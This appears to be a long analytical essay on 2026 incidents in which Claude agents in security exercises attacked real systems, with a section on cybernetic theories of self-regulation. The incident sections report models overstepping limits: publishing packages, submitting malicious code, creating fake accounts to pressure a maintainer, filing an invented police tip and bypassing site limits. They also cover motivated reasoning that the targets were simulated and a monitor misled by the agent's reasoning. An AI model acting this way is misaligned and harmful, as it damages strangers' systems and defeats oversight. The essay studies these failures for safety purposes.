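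Mythos 5 explained away evidence that it was on the real internet by assuming a more elaborate simulation. It wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. A perfect copy of the internet would look the same as the real one, so no observation could count against this hypothesis. But hardly anybody could build such a copy, so an unbiased agent would have considered the hypothesis very unlikely from the start. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

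Anthropic then paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at about action 1,400. Much later, it rose to about 40% just after the system had condensed the record of earlier work to save space. Condensing the record did not change the real situation, so the model's answers must have depended heavily on how its own recent text described that situation. However, the effect was not consistent, since an earlier condensation had lowered the figure.

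The wording of the question also affected how often the model acknowledged possible harm. It did so in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question promised that the model's operators would not read the reply. The evidence about the internet was the same in both versions, so something other than that evidence influenced the answers. Anthropic describes this effect as small.

These experiments concern what the model wrote. To test what would change its conduct, Anthropic used resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in a recorded run, often after editing the record. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan and added details suggesting that the systems were real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, whether the added evidence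 pointed to a real system, a simulated one or neither. In one replay it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

The 88% of replays do not show that the model thought it was attacking strangers, because a model can write that a target might be real while believing there is only a 10% chance that it is. When Anthropic instead added a line stating outright that the address was a live machine on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish it. The model's understanding of the situation affected its conduct, but only when the record left no room for doubt.

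That is a poor policy even for an agent that sincerely thinks it is probably in a simulation. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. If an attack gains something only when the target is simulated and does harm only when it is real, then at 5% the attack is worth making only if the harm would be less than 19 times the gain. Finding a flag in an exercise is worth very little, and breaking into a stranger's systems can do great harm. So the model's stated belief, even if genuine, did not justify going ahead.

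When the questioner asked why it was proceeding, Mythos 5 called its 5% estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It also pointed out that its next step, registering an account, was not the harmful act. In 56% of the cases where the model had admitted some chance of real harm, it responded to this challenge by claiming to be certain that its environment was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back its actions. Revising a probability because it is inconvenient comes close to motivated reasoning as Kunda defined it, although the model may also have treated the question as a prompt to defend itself.

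Researchers cannot yet determine by looking inside a model whether it believed its environment was simulated. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into a paragraph of English. In 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation suggested that it was real. A second tool, which compares internal activity with the typical activity before particular words, found slightly more traces of words like "perhaps" in such passages than in similar ones (11.6% against 8.2%). But the first tool's translations sometimes contain fabrications, and the second tool reports only single words. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

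Some translations of the model's answers to questions included the statement that it was "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the phrase may only describe that text, even though it sounds damning.

### An agent that stopped once

After its target disappeared, the internal research model put more effort into checking whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on the question and ran tests. Security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet.

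Separate instances of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet. The acting model had judged only 31% that way, with 38% pointing to a simulation and 24% ambiguous. This gap is much smaller than the one for Mythos 5, partly because Anthropic measured it over a stretch in which the model was openly debating whether its environment was real, which Mythos 5 barely did.

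The model reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays of this debate. When Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked, but in every replay it began looking for other targets that might be simulated.

Eventually the model recognised a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic had treated this as an encouraging sign, because the one model that stopped unprompted was the newest. Replays from that point suggest that whether the model stopped depended largely on luck.

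| What the researchers changed | Replays in which the model stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Edited the record so that the company looked fictitious | 0% |
| Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Began it with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Began it with a statement that the situation was real | 100% |

If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions depended on one another, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

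The researchers put the statement into the model's own reasoning, where even a neutral statement raised the rate to 14%, so 14% is the fairer baseline for the 100% result. A model whose reasoning already concludes that a target is real may also stop mainly because stopping is the natural continuation of the text. Still, the result suggests that the model would act on the right description once it had one, and that its difficulty was in reaching that description.

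The research model's answers to a hypothetical question support the same conclusion. Anthropic asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It indicated that it would not in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task, usually arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Like Briggs's imaginary robots, the model had a correct moral rule and a false description of the scene, but it produced the false description itself, whereas the robots got theirs from a trickster.

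### Mistaking access for permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, assuming it was authorised to access a real company's system because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. It wrote that it had found a real website with real users, and when Anthropic asked whether the target was a real operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time. But in 75% of answers it also said that it had authorisation to access the system.

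If that is right, the model's behavior should have changed with evidence about permission but not with evidence that the company was real. Anthropic tested this by replaying part of the run with four versions of the record. The table shows how often the model acted against the company's systems in each version.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned, or tried to get round a login | Total |
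|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The explanation predicts this pattern. The last row supports it less strongly than it appears to, because an operator's prohibition is an order as well as evidence. The model might have obeyed it without changing its view of whether it had previously been authorised. The notice on the company's system is a better test because it came from the target, not from anyone the model was working for, and it still cut the rate by two thirds.

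Opus 4.7 was therefore right about the fact that had confused Mythos 5, but it drew the wrong conclusion from it. It assumed that it was allowed to attack any system it could reach. That assumption is harmless in a properly sealed exercise, where everything within reach belongs to the exercise, but it is false once somebody leaves a connection open.

The model had reason to doubt its assumption. When Anthropic asked it how likely three explanations of the system were, it gave an average of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to it. A one in four chance that the system belonged to an unconnected company was enough to require checking before acting. Yet in replays, the model's reasoning raised the question of ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time. When asked who had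 given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

The early version of Opus 4.6 seems to have made a similar mistake. It never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, but in 87% of the passages it treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise. It considered that they might belong to somebody else in only 1% of the passages. Anthropic has examined this incident in less depth than the others.

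### Checks on Anthropic's account

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own product, and the company acknowledges weaknesses in its methods. Other language models did most of the grading, and researchers could not check every verdict by hand. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort a single percentage, but it should have less effect on a comparison between two versions of the same record. The differences in the table for Opus 4.7 are therefore more reliable than any one figure in it.

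Resampling also has an inherent problem, because a replay starts in the middle of a run, often after the model has already done something questionable, and the model may continue partly because it sees that behavior in the record. In longer replays, another Claude model had to invent the result of each action, and an agent might reasonably notice that something was wrong.

Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees these incidents. It judged its models more harshly in its second account than in its first, which counts in its favour, and it published the record of the Mythos 5 run so that others could analyse it. It has not published the other records. It also admitted that a training decision may have made Mythos 5 worse. It had prepared some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model for accepting this, but it left them out of the final version,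 partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now regards leaving them out as a mistake.

Critics in the industry blame many of the year's incidents on lapses in the developers' security, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one outside company built all four test environments. The article calls the incidents a problem in the supply chain for evaluations "rather than four independent model failures".

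The critics are right that a sealed environment would have prevented the harm, and Anthropic agrees. But this does not excuse the models, any more than the operator's inattention excused Uber's software. *The Next Web* also says the environment "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it", repeating a claim that Anthropic has withdrawn. That claim is clearly wrong about Opus 4.7, which wrote that the website was real.

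Anthropic later tested an automated monitor, which failed in much the same way as the July report. The monitor is a language model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and flags dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated the attack as permitted after reading the agent's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left the actions visible, the monitor flagged about half of them.

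METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic promised it wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. These terms are much better than those of an earlier METR review of the company's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had only that report to work from, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

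The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such an investigation should establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether its behaviour can be traced to its training. METR does not appear to have published findings on the Claude incidents by early December 2026. It released a report on Anthropic in November, but that report concerns the speed of AI research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation.

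### The British test

For now, the best independent evidence comes from another incident, in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5 and other models with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's technical paper, as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. In the worst one, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed.

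In this case, the agent's internet connection was not accidental. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the agent wrote that it was probably in 2026 and that GitHub, the site that hosted the project, was "genuinely real". It accepted the evidence that had been explained away in the PyPI case, but still seems to have concluded that the project's developers were part of the exercise.

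*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the incident for AISI by recreating the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. These problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

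The model correctly concluded that the recreated test was a simulation, but it was right only by luck, because its arguments were bad and the same arguments had led it to attack a real person's project. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. AISI's technical paper on the original incident is more cautious, and the passage that Willison quotes says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

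### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases on live websites, some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real sites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their tools. The company judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins.

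Most of these cases involved persistence more than confusion about what was real, but the ones involving forms are closer to the earlier incidents. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that was given a practice copy of a government form. It submitted the real form instead after the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In another test, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission. The model submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page, an ordinary false belief about how a website works.

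The case that drew the most attention also involved Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages, on a Philadelphia police website, was about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 filled in the tip form and wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

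According to *Search Engine Journal*, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anybody. If so, it treated a form that went to detectives as a place to demonstrate a task. The instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. A person with the same instructions would not need a rule against inventing a witness to a murder, but an agent might, and nobody can list everything it should refrain from on a random web page. This is the qualification problem again.

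The police's systems marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic did not notice the tip until 28 September, and the police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Even if the agent made an honest mistake, that would not excuse the company's delay, because its records contained the submission all along. Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations.

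### Suspicion of being tested

Newer models very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. These were tests, so the suspicion was correct, but the figure does not show how often the model would suspect a test during real work. If it did so nearly as often, its suspicion would be almost useless for telling tests from real work.

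The suspicion was correct, because the audits were tests. These percentages do not measure how often a model would suspect a test during real work. If Mythos 5.2 suspected one nearly as often during real work, its suspicion would barely help distinguish tests from real work. A post by cheema criticizes Anthropic for not saying whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

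Tests may understate the danger if a model behaves better because it expects a grade, or overstate it if a model takes liberties because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as Mythos 5 did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports some evidence of overstatement. Models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test instead of the task, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests had some value.

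This is reassuring only if the model recognises real use. The agents in the four incidents attacked real companies while behaving as if they were still in an exercise. The suspicion also makes supervision harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests that many properties that let monitors catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

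An agent can act acceptably without working out whether it is in a test. When two situations look the same, an act that is acceptable in both avoids the error that the earlier proof describes. Here, the agents could have left alone every system that nobody had named as a target. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which cheema quotes, already recommends behaving "as if the consequences may be real". In a simulated exercise, an agent that did this would miss a flag. It would also look less capable than it is, which is a problem for developers, who run these exercises to find out how dangerous a model could be.

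## Theories of what an agent needs to regulate itself

The Claude models in the security tests could recognise signs that a system was real, but this did not keep their actions within acceptable limits. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, offers several theories of what such control requires. It treats regulation as keeping outcomes within acceptable limits despite disturbances, as a thermostat does for a room's temperature despite draughts and sunshine. When an agent regulates itself, the disturbances include its own errors of fact, interpretation or conduct, which it has to detect and correct.

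### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, proved a limit on what any regulator can do. Suppose a care robot has to keep a bedroom between 19 and 21 °C. Its heater adds two degrees and its cooler removes two. The table shows the temperature that each response produces.

| Night | Turns on the heater | Does nothing | Turns on the cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
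| Cold (18 °C) | 20 °C | 18 °C | 16 °C |
| Mild (20 °C) | 22 °C | 20 °C | 18 °C |
| Hot (22 °C) | 24 °C | 22 °C | 20 °C |

Each night needs a different response. A robot with all three responses can always keep the room at 20 °C. A robot without a cooler has only two, and on a hot night the best it can do is leave the room at 22 °C. A robot with a cooler but no heater fails on cold nights instead. Two responses cannot deal with all three nights, however well the robot chooses between them.

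Ashby used "variety" for the number of distinct possibilities. His law of requisite variety applies when the same response never leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances, as in each column of the table. In that case:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances / variety of responses

With three disturbances and two responses, the right-hand side is 1.5, so there must be at least two different temperatures across the three nights. Only one temperature in the table is acceptable, so at least one night will have an unacceptable temperature.

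The condition about columns matters because an agent needs fewer responses when one response works in several situations. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Two of them drink sherry and the third drinks gin, so he needs only two bottles. Similarly, if any temperature from 18 to 22 °C were acceptable, the care robot would not need to do anything on any night.

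A regulator also needs enough information to choose among its responses, as the earlier proof about two situations with one representation implies. If the thermometer shows only "cold" or "not cold", even a robot with both a heater and a cooler will fail on either mild or hot nights, because both register as "not cold".

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, went further and asked what a successful regulator has to be like. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes:

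H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread. An optimal regulator minimizes entropy. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each event in the system it regulates.

To see why, suppose that on mild nights an optimal robot sometimes does nothing and sometimes turns on the heater, so the room ends up at 20 or 22 °C. If it always produced whichever of those temperatures was already more common overall, the outcomes would be less evenly spread and the entropy would fall, so the original robot was not optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its response to an event only if the alternatives lead to the same outcome, and then the variation serves no purpose. The simplest optimal robot turns on the heater on cold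 nights, does nothing on mild ones and turns on the cooler on hot ones. Conant and Ashby call it a model because its responses correspond to the events.

Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone who designs a regulator has to build a model, and that a brain must model its surroundings to succeed, but their proof supports much less. They noted that a regulator that isn't a model in their sense can be just as successful, though it will be unnecessarily complex. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a blog post, also points out that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, and that its definition of a model is so broad that a device that simply copied its input would qualify.

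The measure of success is an even bigger problem for ethics. Entropy is lowest when the outcome is constant, whether that outcome is good or bad, so a hospital in which every patient died would get the best possible score, zero. Conant and Ashby also describe a criterion that requires outcomes to fall within a set of good ones, but they do not use it in the proof.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* later repaired parts of the theorem by replacing the goal of low entropy with high expected utility and allowing for imperfect knowledge. The simplest optimal regulator then bases its response on the probabilities of the system's possible states, given its evidence. The post also gives conditions under which a regulator has to store a model: its decisions are optimal, its information arrives at different times, storing information uses scarce resources, and later information can present it with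 many different decisions.

Suppose a care robot observes the residents in the evening but learns only at midnight whether the nurse wants it to hand out blankets or plan her round. It must remember everything that could affect either job. If the possible jobs are varied enough, the minimum it must store is equivalent to the probabilities it assigns to the residents' possible conditions.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent performs close enough to the best possible across a sufficiently diverse set of goals, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An observer can reconstruct this model from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part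 of an environment in which chance plays a role.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) cover all regulators but use a weaker definition of a model. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable combined states, never leave that set. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. They prove that these beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and receives new information.

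Even a doorstop passes this test. It has only one internal state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The observer also chooses the goal, so the theorem applies equally to a regulator that achieves a harmful goal.

An agent that succeeds at a task must therefore track what the task depends on, which may be very little. If none of a care robot's tasks requires it to tell fainting from sleep, these theorems do not imply that its model distinguishes the two. They also do not explain how an agent could find out that its model is wrong.

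### The ethical regulator theorem

In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, Mick Ashby (2020) observes that a regulator can be effective without being ethical. He adds seven requirements to requisite variety and the good regulator theorem, and claims that the nine together are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical. He thinks a regulator needs only six of them to be effective. The table groups the nine by whether they concern knowledge, capacity or values.

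| Group | Requisite | What it demands | Needed just to be effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Truth | Reliable information about the past and present, reliably interpreted | Yes |
| Knowledge | Predictability | A model good enough to rank actions by their effects | Yes |
| Knowledge | Transparency | Proof, available to others afterwards, that the regulator acted ethically | No |
| Capacity | Variety | A range of actions as rich as the range of situations | Yes |
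| Capacity | Intelligence | The ability to select the best action | Yes |
| Capacity | Influence | A way for actions to affect the regulated system | Yes |
| Capacity | Integrity | Resistance to tampering, and monitoring for violations | No |
| Values | Purpose | Goals in a clear order of priority | Yes |
| Values | Ethics | Rules in a clear order of priority, which override the goals | No |

To prove that each of his nine requirements is necessary, Mick Ashby asks whether a regulator could be effective or ethical without it, and he considers the answers obvious. His claim that the requirements are sufficient relies on the systems he has examined, which range from cash machines to juries. He admits that a single counterexample would refute this claim, in which case he would add the missing requirement and make the claim again. Ross Ashby's law follows from stated conditions by arithmetic,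 but Mick Ashby gives no formal definitions from which his requirements could follow, so his "theorem" is really a checklist.

Some of the requirements do not look necessary either. A doorstop is effective without any intelligence, although Mick Ashby could reply that it does not count as a cybernetic regulator. Transparency is harder to defend as a condition of acting ethically. Ashby argues that demanding trust without proof makes betrayal possible, which is a good reason to make machines keep records. But a nurse who comforts a frightened resident at night, unseen and unrecorded, has acted ethically even if nobody can ever prove it.

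The list is more useful as a guide to inspection, which Mick Ashby compares to a restaurant hygiene inspection. For each requirement, inspectors ask whether the system is adequate, how it could fail or be subverted, and how its designers could improve it. These questions would have been useful before the crashes described earlier. Uber's test car failed the truth requirement because it interpreted good sensor data unreliably. Waymo's cars wrongly prioritized staying out of a bus's way over waiting for it.

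He also represents effectiveness as the product of six scores between 0 and 1, one for each requirement. Six scores of 0.9 would give only 0.53, and a single score of 0 would make the product 0. He says nobody can calculate meaningful values for these scores, so the formula only expresses the idea that one serious weakness can ruin the whole system.

Mick Ashby requires a regulator to seek the truth well enough to cope with uncertainty, misinterpretation and deliberate deception, much as a good judge reaches reliable verdicts from unreliable evidence. Its information need not be perfectly accurate, so an agent with incomplete knowledge could still meet the requirement. This standard is closer to justification than to correctness. It also covers interpretations, so a care robot with perfect sensors but no label for fainting would fail it.

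The comparison with a judge does not settle how reliable an agent must be. Criminal courts convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt because they consider it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. A care robot that applied the same standard before calling the nurse would ignore a 10% chance that a resident was unconscious. To judge whether an agent seeks the truth well enough, inspectors must therefore consider how bad each mistake would be, which depends on values.

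A more serious limitation of the value requirements is that a machine that reliably enforced the laws of Nazi Germany could meet all nine requirements. In an earlier abstract with the same title as the 2020 paper, Mick Ashby wrote that being ethical is "absolute with respect to a particular ethical schema", meaning a set of prioritised rules that a machine can load like a plug-in. The 2020 paper ties each schema to the laws of a country or state because a schema "can encode any ethics, good or evil".

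He accepts this and leaves the problem of bad laws to politics. But to call a law evil, he needs a standard other than the law, and his theorem does not contain one. The theorem can be used to certify only that a machine reliably follows its rules. This still has some value, since inspectors need a public standard and few people would want each manufacturer to choose its own morality.

Whether a machine follows rules reliably also depends on how it classifies what it sees. Mick Ashby thinks that lawmakers should settle ethical dilemmas in advance, so that machines only have to obey. But he also gives the example of a faulty neural network that mistakes a boy leading a cow for a calf leading a man. A car with a clear rule to protect people before animals might then protect the cow instead of the boy. Its records could reveal the mistake afterwards, but the rule would not have prevented it.

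### Why outcomes alone may not be enough

*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) applies requisite variety to an agent's values. A utility function gives each option a score, and the agent chooses the highest-scoring option. If people's moral judgements depend on facts that the function leaves out, it will get some cases wrong. Aliman and Kester argue that functions of the form U(s′) have this problem, since they score only the state s′ that results from an act, as in classical utilitarianism.

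Suppose that by morning one resident has no blanket and her neighbour has two. The robot may have given her blanket to the neighbour because she asked it to, or taken it while she slept. If s′ records only who has which blankets, U(s′) must be the same in both cases. Most people would approve of the first and condemn the second, so the score will be wrong about at least one.

Aliman and Kester propose U(s, a, s′), which also depends on the starting state s and the act a. The starting state distinguishes the resident who asked from the one who was asleep. The act matters if the robot got the blanket from a resident who was awake by falsely telling her that it needed washing. They base the proposal partly on dyadic morality, Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's psychological theory that people judge an act to be more immoral the more clearly they see an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable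 victim. Such a judgement requires information about the agent, the act and the victim, as well as the result.

They also add a subscript, giving U<sub>x</sub>(s, a, s′), because judgements depend on the person x who makes them, including that person's bodily feelings, surroundings and past experience. To combine the judgements of a whole society, they suggest that each person distribute weights among measurable factors and specify how each factor should affect the score. The agent would then add up everybody's results. People would have to agree on the possible factors, the method of adding, and a way to check the results, such as measuring well-being over time. Since moral opinions change, society would update the function regularly, much as it holds elections.

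A defender of U(s′) can reply that the resulting state may include its history. "She has no blanket because the robot took it" is then a different outcome from "she has no blanket because she gave it away". U(s′) can make every distinction that U(s, a, s′) can if the state is described in enough detail. Aliman and Kester's argument therefore counts against outcome descriptions that leave out how the outcome came about. It is still a useful warning to engineers, who have to keep such descriptions manageable.

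A utility function that captured the full variety of human moral judgement would also reproduce its faults, including omission bias and the preference for saving the physically fit that appeared in the Moral Machine survey. Adding up scores can sacrifice a minority, too. If nine residents rate an act at +1 and the tenth, whom it harms, rates it at −5, the total is +4. Aliman and Kester allow legal rules to act as constraints, which could protect the tenth resident, but the utility function itself would not.

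They tested none of this on a working system and acknowledge that an attacker could still make an agent with suitable values act unethically by deceiving its perception. An accidental perception error has the same effect. If the robot records a woman who has fainted as "asleep", U(s, a, s′) will evaluate the wrong starting state.

### Two designs for agents that check themselves

*Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support* (Kennedy, 2022) proposes an agent that monitors and corrects its own reasoning, an ability called metacognition. Kennedy starts with a deliberately biased agent, M1. In her example, a manager under pressure decides on workloads and redundancies based on what came up in meetings with other managers, and forgets the employees who were not there. A second model, M0, describes the decision process the agent ought to follow, which includes considering the consequences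 for vulnerable people. M0 should come from a democratic process and does not have to be perfect.

The self-correcting agent, M2, has the same biases as M1 but compares its reasoning with M0 and adjusts. It might notice that it is about to act on impulse without considering relevant information, and start to deliberate instead. M3 uses this ability to advise another agent, for example by explaining that it was first drawn to the same option and why it changed its mind, and M4 advises people in the same way.

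This could work well when the agent has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it, like the models that detected a problem with a request when told to check its feasibility. It is less suited to errors in M0. If M0 requires the manager to consider "all employees" and that category omits agency workers, M2 will find nothing wrong with a decision that ignores them. M3 might not help either. In the simplest version, it shares M1's experience of the environment, which makes its advice easy for M1 to understand but means it may miss the same facts. Kennedy leaves agents with different experiences for later research and hopes that people and agents will eventually correct each other. Her paper is a research plan and reports no results.

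In *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord describe a robot that checks whether its actions are its own. They wrote its reasoning in a formal logic that can express beliefs, intentions and obligations, including beliefs about itself as "I". The philosopher John Perry illustrated why such beliefs matter with a story about following a trail of sugar round a supermarket. He knew that some shopper was making a mess, but could stop it only once he realised that he was that shopper.

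In one simulation, a robot has a duty to help injured comrades, but whenever it intends to help, a virus takes over its actions and makes it attack the injured person instead. If the robot has no knowledge about its control over its own actions, it carries out the attack. Its logic then implies that it intended both to help and to harm, which is a contradiction.

Bello and colleagues then add a rule that lets the robot recognise actions as its own. If the robot intended to do something, observes itself doing it and knows of no other cause of the result, it concludes that its intention caused the result. If it observes itself doing something it did not intend, it shuts down. With this rule, the robot detects the hijacking and stops the attack. When there is no virus, it helps its comrade normally.

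The robot does not have to know anything about the virus, which is a strength. However, the simulation assumes that every agent perceives everything that happens. If a virus also altered the robot's perception so that the attack looked like first aid, the robot's intention would match what it observed, and the check would pass. The check would also pass if a care robot intended to dim the lamp for a resident it believed was asleep, when she had fainted. Shutting down can also cause harm, especially if the robot is supporting somebody's weight.

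### When the checker shares the error

Both designs have the same weakness, and a small calculation shows how much it can matter. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and a proportion c of them come from a fault that its checker shares and so never detects. The checker misses 10% of the rest. The number of mistakes that get through is:

100 × [c + 0.1 × (1 − c)]

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and a checker misses all those caused by faults it shares with the agent but catches 90% of the rest. If they share no faults, 10 mistakes get through. If shared faults cause half the mistakes, 55 get through. Catching every mistake in the other half would lower this only to 50, while reducing the shared proportion to a quarter would lower it to about 33. In this case, making the checker more independent helps more than making it more careful.

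Mick Ashby discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control system relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the aircraft's nose to the airflow. When the sensor failed on a flight in October 2018, the system responded as if the plane were climbing too steeply and forced its nose down. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board, and a second crash less than five months later killed 157. A checker that used the same sensor would have missed the error. A second sensor would have shown that the two readings disagreed, but not which one was right.

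A language model and the model monitoring it can share an interpretation of a situation as well as a sensor. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once the monitor could no longer read the agent's mistaken account of its situation.

An independent checker can make its own mistakes, as Waymo's remote assistant did. So when an agent and its checker disagree, it is often safer to choose an act that is acceptable whichever of them is right than to let the checker decide.

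An agent can also learn from the effects of its actions, which Mick Ashby recommends monitoring. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond to the resulting error. If icy air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin trigger heat production before its blood cools. A centre in its brain can also respond, but only after the blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby consider the second method inferior because it can never remove all variation.

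Like Arkin's counter of simulated guilt, however, the second method does not depend on a correct explanation of the harm, which is an advantage for an agent with faulty categories. But somebody may have to suffer before the agent learns anything, and faulty categories can hide the harm as well as its cause. If the care robot looked at the woman again in the morning and could still choose only among "awake", "asleep" and "absent", it might record a peaceful night. The nurse's notes could correct the robot if it read them and changed what it did the next night.

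## Tests of whether AI agents correct their own mistakes

To correct a mistake, an agent has to notice it, admit it, change course and keep to the change. Researchers who studied the 2026 security incidents have tested AI agents on each of these steps, mostly by questioning them partway through a recorded run or by replaying the run with an altered record. The agents often admitted a mistake when somebody pointed it out, but they changed their behavior much less reliably.

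### Noticing a mistake

In their recreation of the British test, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted several models just before the point where Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project. Some models continued the attack. In 11–57% of these runs, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the models may have noticed the danger without writing it down, but they still continued the attack.

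The researchers also asked the models whether the project's maintainer, the person who runs it, was real, and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. In the most common, a model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that no legitimate exercise would require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack.

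Every invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers take this as evidence of a form of motivated reasoning. However, the count is a rough measure because a model that correctly concludes that the maintainer is real has no reason to argue that he isn't. The count therefore partly reflects how often each model got the answer wrong.

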